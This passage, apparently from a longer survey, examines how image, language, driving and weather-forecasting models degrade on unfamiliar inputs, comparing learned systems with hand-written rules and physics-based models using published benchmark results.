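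Broad training also helps in a less remarkable way, by including cases that would otherwise be unfamiliar, as recordings from Thule would have included the moon. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that this explains much of CLIP's success with sketches and paintings, which researchers had taken as evidence that CLIP generalizes well from photographs. A web collection used to train such models contained at least 16 million sketches, paintings and similar images. When they left such images out and trained CLIP on 57 million natural images, it did noticeably worse on sketches, paintings and the like.

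A high score on unusual cases may mean that a large language model generalizes, or that the same cases were in its training data. These two explanations are still hard to separate in the largest models because, as *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out, the contents of their training sets are mostly unknown.

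## How much natural variation can learned systems handle now?

Researchers usually measure how well a system handles natural variation by changing its inputs in ordinary ways that leave the right answers the same, then counting the extra mistakes. In image recognition, which has the longest record of such tests, models trained on broad data now lose much less accuracy than the networks of the 2010s did. Language models handle most changes of wording, but even the best sometimes get an easy question wrong after correctly answering the same question or a very similar one.

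### Degraded and freshly collected photographs

Much of the early evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs degraded in 15 ways, such as grainy noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, labelled 76 percent of the original photographs correctly but only about 39 percent of the degraded ones, averaged over all types and levels.

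ResNet-50's accuracy depended heavily on the type of damage. It still got about 68 percent of pictures right when the brightness changed, but only about 29 percent when they were grainy. Within each type, accuracy generally fell from one level of damage to the next instead of collapsing at the mildest level, so on average the model showed graceful degradation, though the decline was steep.

Several years of progress had not reduced the loss in percentage points. The accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, fell 35 points, from about 56 percent on the original photographs to about 21 percent on the degraded ones. The newer ResNet-50 lost about 37 points, but because it started from a higher score, it kept about half of its accuracy, while AlexNet kept less than two fifths.

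Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tried a milder change in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure for building ImageNet as closely as they could and collected 10,000 new photographs, now called ImageNetV2. Although nothing was wrong with the pictures, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. That looks like the sudden drop just outside familiar cases that critics had described in expert systems.

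Most of the drop probably came from the way the new photographs were selected. The procedure kept a photograph if enough people agreed that it matched its label, but a small sample of people gives a noisy estimate of how many would agree. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this noise had let in harder photographs than intended. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Accuracy can therefore fall because the new cases are harder for anybody, even if the system isn't brittle.

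The networks that did best on the old photographs also tended to do best on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues found the same pattern for many other changes, including satellite images from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. Accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, though the second was usually lower. This gives some reason to hope that ordinary progress will reduce brittleness. But the pattern was weak for some kinds of synthetic damage and for tissue slides from a new hospital. The pneumonia networks that learned to recognize hospitals are a similar exception, because they scored higher on pooled X-rays without doing better in Indiana.

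CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, departed from the pattern in the other direction. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford, Jong Wook Kim and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. The two had the same accuracy on the original test, so their drops in accuracy on other tests are easy to compare.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
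|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet: household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

On sketches, ResNet-101 lost 51 points of accuracy and CLIP lost 16. Mayilvahanan's experiments later showed that some of CLIP's advantage came from sketches in its training data, so the table is weaker evidence than it appears that CLIP can handle unfamiliar pictures. For a user, it makes little difference whether a model generalizes or was trained on similar pictures, as long as later pictures also resemble its training data.

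### Why a gradual average can hide abrupt failures

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were running these tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) concludes that robustness does not depend simply on a model's size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews a test of 14 kinds of visual damage across seven benchmarks, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. It also reviews a test of 84 CLIP models and ten kinds of damage, in which the design of the part that processes the image strongly affected how well a model handled blur.

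The same review describes one way the decline happens. A CLIP model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and it can tell a dog from a truck because their lists differ. As the damage gets worse, the lists for all pictures move closer together, including those within each category, so the model has less to distinguish one thing from another. This kind of decline could well be gradual, at least until the differences become too small to separate the categories.

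A model's average accuracy can fall smoothly even when it fails abruptly on each image. Suppose fog thickens in ten steps over ten photographs, and the model fails on one more photograph at each step. Its accuracy falls from 100 percent to 0, ten points at a time, but each photograph goes from a right label to a wrong one in a single step. An engineer who needs to know about one particular photograph can learn from the accuracy curve only how likely a failure is. *VisMoDAl* (2025) makes this limitation explicit by defining robustness to such damage as average performance in common conditions, not worst-case performance.

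Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If mild blur corrects eight answers out of 100 and makes five others wrong, accuracy rises by three points, although 13 answers have changed. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, with 19 kinds of damage at five levels. They found that mild damage could raise a model's accuracy while making its answers less stable. Sometimes a model kept the same answer but gave it a lower probability, so it was closer to failing than its score showed.

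The test uses questions whose answers were known to change when an image is damaged, so it exaggerates how often this happens with ordinary pictures. It is still more informative than an accuracy score because it follows each question across levels of damage, showing that some changes last as the damage gets worse and others are temporary. If an answer is right at levels 1 and 3 but wrong at level 2, then passing tests on both sides of a case does not show that the case is safe, which was Parnas's complaint about software in general.

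### Changed numbers, added details and new wording

For language models, natural variation includes questions that are phrased differently or contain irrelevant details. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

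Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered the weakest model's accuracy by about 65 points and that of o1-preview, then among the best at reasoning, by 17.5.

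These were sudden drops, since adding one clause that didn't affect the answer made a model fail a problem it had solved. A likely explanation is that almost every number in a school problem is needed, so a model that has learned to use them all is right until a problem includes an irrelevant one. This shortcut is similar to ALVINN's reliance on the ditch.

Sometimes a small change does alter the problem. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factors into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, but if the 6 becomes a 7, the equation has no real solution and this method fails. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 hard competition problems so that the original line of solution no longer worked. The score of o1-mini fell by about 16 points and that of a Gemini model by about 13. Some errors came from applying the old method without checking that it still fitted. The test resembles what happens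 when a user brings a case that only looks routine, though it isn't quite a test of natural variation, because the new problems may also be harder.

Both papers tested models that are now about two years old. Current models do much better on demanding problems, and the better ones do so across repeated runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set of engineering questions in every run. The exam that Google researchers published in November 2026, described below, tests current models on close variants of easy questions, and the best models answer nearly all correctly on a single try. Distraction and small changes still cause errors, but the best models no longer lose as much accuracy on simple questions as models did in 2024.

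Rewording alone now seems to have little effect on models' average answers, at least for opinions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire about views of the world without changing their meaning, then gave the new version to eight models ten times each. The models' average scores hardly moved (correlation 0.99 with the originals, and a typical difference of 0.15 points on the scale). This rules out the possibility that the models were reproducing answers to a published questionnaire they had seen in training.

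The experiment is weaker evidence about single answers, because its scores are averages over several items and ten repetitions, so shifts in opposite directions would mostly cancel out. On a separate list of 119 positions, repeated answers from the same model disagreed 13 percent of the time on average, ranging from 5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experiment also measures stability rather than accuracy, since an opinion has no right answer.

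### The same question asked again

The tests with fog and rewording don't measure how much a model's output varies when the input stays the same. MYCIN gave the same recommendation whenever it received the same answers, but a language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Two runs on an identical question can therefore differ, and if only one fails, nothing in the input can explain why.

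Researchers now often report two scores when a model attempts each question several times. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, while pass^k counts it only if all k are right. *τ-bench* (2024), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, introduced pass^k and tested agents, meaning models that act through software tools, on simulated customer service. GPT-4o, a leading model that year, completed fewer than half the tasks on a single try, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 percent.

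Two years later the best agents are much more consistent. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on 226 questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. The published counts make it possible to compare the share of questions a model answers correctly in a typical run with the share it answers correctly in all three.

| Model | Right in a single run, on average | Right in all three runs | Wrong in all three runs |
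|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 81% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 81% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 37% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 89 percent of the 226 questions correctly in a typical run, and it answered 85 percent correctly in all three runs. If its errors had been random, with the same chance of success on every question, it would have got only about 70 percent right all three times. Most of its errors were on the same questions each time. A typical run had about 25 errors, and 20 of them were on questions it got wrong in every run.

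That is good for consistency, but it limits how much a user can learn by rerunning the model and comparing answers. The Eastport panel's idea of running several versions of a program had the same difficulty, since it helps only if the versions fail independently. GPT-6 Luna is less accurate and less predictable. It was right in some runs and wrong in others on 100 questions, so a second run would expose many more of its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time on almost the same number of questions, although Sonnet did better in a typical run.

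Consistency also depended on the kind of task. When the six leading models in *EarthRecord* had to be right in all three runs instead of one, their scores fell 6.8 points on mapping questions but only 2.4 points on questions they could answer by calculating from recorded variables.

A single run can hide such differences between models. Of the 25 engineering problems that GPT-6 Astra solved every time, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three runs. But the margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, so someone who tested each model once could not have been sure that one was better. A model may also solve about the same number of problems in each run but not the same ones. For both reasons, a leaderboard is much less useful to a buyer who needs the right answer every time than to one who can check the answers and try again.

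### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), combines repeated runs with small changes to the questions. It has 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least some leading models get wrong. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

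Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with failures that people had posted on social media after new models came out. They sorted a trial set of 500 questions into 23 narrow skills, such as following a strict rule, doing simple sums or recognizing how objects behave. Then they wrote new questions that could not have been in the models' training data. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd.

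Between May and June 2026, Google DeepMind gave each candidate question for Humanity's First Exam to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one model made a mistake. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final exam covers 20 skills. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that differ in wording, objects or layout.

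Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Given several chances at each family of questions, they succeeded at least once in every family, so none of the skills was beyond them. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 92.4.

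Smaller and cheaper models did far worse on the same measure. The lowest consistent score in the paper's main comparison was 18.6 percent, although every model in that comparison could solve at least 98.5 percent of the families when one success was enough. One success from such a low-scoring model is almost no evidence that its next attempt will succeed.

Part of the fall from 97 to 86 percent would be expected even if the changes in wording had no effect. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of being right on each of four attempts will get all four right 0.97⁴ = 89 percent of the time. The lower score shows that the models' remaining errors are scattered across many families rather than confined to a few they always fail, but it does not by itself show that the variations caused errors. The errors on the satellite questions were much more concentrated, which is why Claude Opus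 5.5 lost so little there when it had to be right three times.

The cause of a miscount may not matter much to someone relying on the answer. A program that counts mugs correctly in three pictures and miscounts them in a fourth has failed abruptly, in a case that a person would consider the same as the others. Whether the cause is a random slip or sensitivity to layout, an engineer could not infer success on the fourth picture from success on the first three, in the way that Parnas's engineer could infer the result at ten and a half tonnes from the results at ten and eleven.

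The exam is a poor measure of how often models fail in everyday use. It exaggerates the failure rate because a filter removed the questions that the five earlier models found reliably easy. But the filter used models from the spring of 2026, and newer ones still made mistakes on questions of this kind in November.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions require visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the error occurs before the reasoning starts. A model that has misread which mugs are steaming can reason about them at length and still count the wrong ones. Weak perception is a particular problem for systems used mainly for visual tasks.

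### Maven in the snow

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the system now helps American commanders choose targets. *NYT*, York's (2024) article for the Kyiv Independent, repeats Bloomberg's report that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that the training data showed mostly deserts.

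Maven lost half its accuracy in snow, an ordinary condition for a European war, and this is the kind of failure that critics in the 1980s expected. But two numbers can't show whether the decline was sudden. Maven might have lost a little accuracy in light snow and nearly all of it in deep snow, or it might have failed as soon as snow covered the ground. York's article also gives no figure for how well soldiers identify tanks in snow. Snow makes tanks harder for people to see too, just as some of ImageNetV2's photographs were harder for people to label, so the 30-point drop may overstate the machine's particular weakness.

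Besides snow, the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven. Tank damage is predictable in war, but a detector trained only on pictures of intact tanks has had no opportunity to learn what a damaged one looks like.

Maven's users could at least have it adapted quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast, Manson recalls that in February 2022 the software was not suited to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian armour on its way to Kyiv. They then began to find things. Retraining was faster than the several days DARPA had described for reprogramming a radar, but both remedies required somebody to notice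 the failure and collect the missing cases. According to the review of Manson's book, a single algorithm requires perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

More recent figures for Maven measure its speed. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. These figures do not show whether Maven now recognizes a tank in snow. Steckler writes that current software for military drones detects known categories of equipment reasonably well, but that the usual type of model has stopped improving much on leading tests. The best versions small enough to run on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than those in the laboratory.

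Civilian driverless cars have a much better supply of training examples. According to Steckler, Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. The cars still have trouble with some weather and with unexpected obstacles, and remote staff help in difficult situations. Adding the missing cases to the training data can also cause new failures. When researchers trained driverless cars on crash data, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often.

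An overall accuracy figure would hide most of the difference in performance between conditions. Suppose a detector finds 60 percent of tanks on clear days and 30 percent in snow, and a tenth of its test images are snowy. Its reported accuracy would be 57 percent, only three points below its accuracy on clear days, but a unit fighting in snow would have a detector that finds only 30 percent of tanks.

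## What happens when programmed and learned systems face the same unfamiliar cases?

Maven's performance dropped in snow, but the published figures include no hand-written tank detector tested in the same snow, so the drop does not show that learning was the wrong method. A fair test gives both kinds of system the same task and the same change in conditions. Researchers have come fairly close to this in translation, driving and weather forecasting, although only the driving tests involve rules that people wrote for the task.

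### Translating text from an unfamiliar field

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural translation with the phrase-based method it was replacing. Phrase-based systems are statistical, so they also learn from data. They collect matching pairs of short phrases from translated documents, count how often each pairing occurs, and assemble a sentence from the most likely pairs. But they store these pairs as separate entries in a table, so they can't translate a word that has no entry, much as MYCIN couldn't match a name missing from its lists. A neural system has no such table and can always produce a next word. The comparison is therefore evidence about how systems with explicit entries fail, not about how rules written by experts fail.

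Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a phrase-based German-English translation system on each of five collections: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They tested every system on all five, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. On text from their own field, the neural systems averaged 31 and the phrase-based systems 32. Across the 20 pairings of a training field with a different test field, the neural systems averaged 4 and the phrase-based systems 7. Both kinds did much worse outside their training field, though the phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 pairings.

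The phrase-based and neural systems differed more in how they failed. For the German subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which any English reader can see is wrong. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software texts produced "Switches to paused". A reader without German can't tell that these translations are unrelated to the original.

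Some translations of the same sentence were exceptions. The neural system trained on laws produced "Sughum gravecorn", which is obviously not a translation, while the phrase-based system trained on the Koran produced the plausible "And you see". These individual examples don't show how often each kind of system failed silently.

In a separate test on news articles, the two systems had the same overall quality, but on words that never occurred in training, the neural system was right 60 percent of the time and the phrase-based one 53 percent. The neural system splits words into pieces, which let it translate the unseen "choreographiertes" as "choreographed", while the phrase-based system left the word in German. In a sentence saying that police closed in on a man, the phrase-based system also left the verb "einkesselte" in German, but the neural system wrote that the police stabbed him. The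 fitted curve in the example with A's and B's had the same strength and weakness.

Neural systems soon scored as well as phrase-based ones on unfamiliar fields. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports scores of 11.8 for neural and 11.7 for phrase-based translation. A neural system trained on all the fields averaged 35.4 on the same texts, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity rather than the difficulty of the texts. The old scores are a poor guide to current language models, which train on text from so many fields that few documents can be as unfamiliar to them as a film subtitle was to a system trained only on medical documents.

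### A driving formula from 2000

Driving offers a closer comparison, because people did write the rules. In nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, a planner receives a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby, then has to steer a car for 15 seconds. It earns up to 100 points for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping clear of other cars, but it usually scores zero if it causes a collision or leaves the road.

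Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested planners on 1,118 ordinary scenes. The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following a lane behind another car:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* a safety margin. Engineers set the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ by hand. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, s* is 10 metres, and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15. The car speeds up at 0.74 metres per second squared if the gap is 40 metres, and brakes at 0.76 metres per second squared if the gap is 8 metres.

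This formula scored 77, while the best learned planner scored 72. Dauner and colleagues then built a planner called PDM-Closed around the formula, and it scored 92. PDM-Closed runs the formula at five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds, and chooses the one that does best on safety, progress and following traffic rules.

They took this as evidence against the common claim that rules generalize badly. That claim is too broad, because people wrote the formula by hand without listing every case it would handle. Nobody had to think of a gap of 23 metres for the car to respond sensibly to one, and in normal traffic the formula's output changes gradually with the gap, as Parnas wanted.

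The learned planners mostly imitated recorded human drivers. One of them, PDM-Open, was the best at predicting where the human had driven, scoring 86 out of 100 on a separate prediction test, compared with 38 for the formula. But it scored only 54 at driving. In one scene, its small errors compounded until the car left the road. Pomerleau had prevented this problem in ALVINN by adding shifted images.

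The test favoured the rules in some ways. PDM-Closed chose its paths with a scoring function that closely resembled the benchmark's own, while the learned planners were trained to copy people. The other cars in the simulation followed the same driving formula as PDM-Closed. The simulator supplied exact positions, so no planner had to recognize anything, which is the part of driving where hand-written rules have done worst. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unseen towns or new kinds of scene.

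### Crashed cars and jaywalkers

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tests programmed and learned planners on the same unfamiliar cases. The researchers altered nuPlan recordings to make 80 rare scenes, ten each of eight kinds, including construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and forced lane changes. Any planners that were trained had trained only on the ordinary recordings.

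The table adds two newer planners from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The scores for rare scenes also count whether the car gets past the obstacle or into the right lane, so the two columns are not exactly comparable.

| Planner | Kind | Ordinary scenes | Rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
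| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |
| FlowDrive | Learned, newer | 85 | 37 |
| Mosaic | Mixed, newer | 94 | 54 |

Every planner's score fell sharply, and in 2024 the rule-based planners still scored higher than the learned ones. The 30 scenes that required a lane change show what the scores measured. PDM-Closed and the plain formula cannot change lanes, so they never reached the required lane, but they also never collided or left the road. PDM-Open reached it in 40 percent of the scenes and collided in 57 percent. Urban Driver reached it in 30 percent and left the road in 70 percent.

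Writing a planner's rules by hand does not ensure that it fails safely. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested the formula with an added rule for changing lanes. That version reached the right lane in 52 percent of the scenes, more than any other planner, but collided in 20 percent. The other two rule-based planners had clean records because they never tried to change lanes.

The scoring also rewarded them for this. PDM-Closed earned 62 points on lane changes that it never made, which accounts for much of its lead. When a crashed car blocked its lane, however, it got stuck behind the wreck and scored zero.

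More recent learned planners have caught up on ordinary driving. Le Large and colleagues list a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in a simulator, with no training data from nuPlan. Its success suggests that imitation caused much of the learned planners' trouble in 2023. It is also a good result under distribution shift, since the nuPlan roads were new to GIGAFLOW. On rare scenes, FlowDrive is within about 4 points of PDM-Closed, whereas the best learned planner in 2024 was 17 points behind. The list has no GIGAFLOW score for those scenes.

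### Planners that combine rules and learning

Mixed designs have the highest scores on rare scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model read a description of the scene once a second and pick an action from a short list, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle. PDM-Closed then computed the exact path. This combination scored 53 with a small Llama model from 2023, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone. Language models that had to produce the path themselves scored between 16 and 22.

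The improvement depended on the model, since the same design with GPT-3.5 scored 40. Even the better version sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. In the lane-change scenes it reached the right lane 43 percent of the time but collided in 13 percent, so it was less safe than the underlying rules on their own. These language models are several generations old, and current ones might well choose better.

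In Mosaic, PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive with some hand-written path selection each propose a path several times a second. A hand-written check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if everyone else kept their current speed. A scoring formula picks the better of the paths that pass, and if neither passes, the car brakes hard.

Le Large and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. On the ordinary scenes, each planner in its original form caused 25 collisions. The combination caused 16 with the check and 40 without it. With the check but no second planner, PDM-Closed caused 17 and FlowDrive caused 15. The safety gain therefore came from the check, which was stricter than the planners' own, rather than from having two planners. The second planner mainly reduced the number of scenes that scored zero, to 17 from 28 for PDM-Closed and 23 for FlowDrive.

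Their figures also allow a test of the Eastport panel's hope that separately built parts would fail independently. PDM-Closed's path failed the check in 0.45 percent of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37 percent. If these failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.0017 percent of steps. Both actually failed in 0.12 percent, roughly 70 times as often, presumably because some situations are hard for any planner. Even so, in five out of six cases where at least one path failed, the other passed, so these two very different designs were a useful backup for each other.

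On the rare scenes, Mosaic scored 54 and FlowDrive with its path selection scored 44. The most impressive part of this gain came from scenes with crashed cars, where each planner scored zero alone and Mosaic, which combines them, scored 30. But more than half of the gain over FlowDrive came from lane changes in medium and heavy traffic, where Mosaic scored 62 and 63. PDM-Closed gets almost the same scores there without ever changing lanes, so part of Mosaic's gain may come only from learning when to stay in its lane. Mosaic also gained nothing in construction zones, where both planners did badly and it scored 18.

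### Forecasting record heat

Weather services have long used numerical models based on physics. Such a model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of current conditions, and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate step by step what happens next in each cell. Unlike expert rules, these equations were not obtained by asking forecasters how they decide, and energy is conserved even on the hottest day ever recorded. If a physical model forecast unfamiliar weather better than a learned one, that would therefore be weak evidence about programs like MYCIN. But the comparison can show how well a learned system copes outside its examples when the alternative does not depend on examples in the same way.

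The learned models also depend on physics. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and they usually start each forecast from conditions estimated with such a model.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than in the same month of any year from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the training data. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, though one heatwave can produce many because each grid cell and time counts separately.

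Over the whole year, most of the learned models forecast temperature better than HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. But HRES forecast record-breaking conditions better at nearly every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records and forecast temperatures that were too low for the heat records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the old record was exceeded, as if the forecasts were held near the most extreme value in the training data. This is graceful degradation in the sense that the error rises steadily instead of jumping. The error is also silent, because someone reading the forecast would see an ordinary hot day.

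Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, objected that the two kinds of forecast predicted different things. The learned models in that test were trained to minimize squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day has a four-in-five chance of reaching 36°C and a one-in-five chance of reaching 41°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 37°C, so such a model never predicts a record on these days, although one occurs on one in five of them. HRES runs a single simulation, so it would predict 41°C about as often as it happens, though often on the wrong days.

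This explains the missing records well, but the larger errors less well. When a record falls in the example, the average is always 4 degrees too low, yet its mean squared error is slightly smaller than that of a simulation that is right one time in five and otherwise 5 degrees too low. However, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES also had much smaller errors on record days than the average of many physics-based simulations, so the disadvantage is not unique to learned models, whatever the full reason for it.

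The test compared three ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 50 or more, that together give a probability for each outcome. The two learned ensembles were Google's WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and the physics-based one was the European Centre's. The table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability that a record would be broken and the outcome (1 if it was broken, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

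| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles clearly performed better, and the physics-based ensemble missed about two in five records altogether. The second row for the physics-based ensemble shows a small mixed design, in which a formula with a few coefficients, fitted to two earlier years of forecasts, adjusts the physics output. This correction reduced the missed records to the level of the learned ensembles, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records and still scored worse overall.

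The size of the learned models' advantage depends on the reference data. ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis both estimate past weather, but ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. The results in the table use the operational analysis, which was also the data for the learned models' final training. Their advantage was smaller when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score on records in the forecasts for three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues then checked all the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles were ahead by 7 to 19 percent. This is the most convincing of the three checks, although it covers only one year and one variable.

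A local record is also only mildly novel. A temperature that London has never had in July may be common in Madrid, and the training data for a global model include many examples from Madrid. Wessel and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out poor performance on weather unlike anything in the training data.

### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created unfamiliar cases for FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every moment removed when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above existed anywhere. Then they tested both on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

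The full version forecast the storms' development fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In the other version's forecasts, storms strengthened to about the limit of its training data and then barely strengthened further. When it started from a storm already beyond that limit, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate storm and gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate." Kang and colleagues found a similar drift towards a typical answer in other networks, but here the typical answer looks like a real forecast.

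The cause was almost certainly the missing storms. A third version, trained with the same amount of data removed at random but with the strong storms kept, did about as well as the full one. The version trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather and the paths of strong storms as well as the full version did, so the usual tests would not have exposed the problem.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific. These versions of the model could still forecast intense storms in the ocean whose strong storms had been removed, though usually less well than the version trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because those storms draw their energy from a different process. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms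 to a new region, but it could not forecast storms stronger than those it had trained on. The experiment tested one fairly early model and did not compare it with a physics-based one, so it shows a weakness of learning but not how much better a physics-based model would have done.

Newer learned models have been competitive with physics-based ones on real storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the European physics-based ensemble did for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble's were more accurate. The learned model's winds were about as weak as those in ERA5, which is known to understate cyclone winds, so part of the shortfall may come from flawed training examples rather than difficulty with extremes.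 The paper also cites another benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ones.

A storm's path can also be unfamiliar. Pangu-Weather, one of the learned models in Zhang's test, forecast the tracks of typhoons from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than they did on the few typhoons that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

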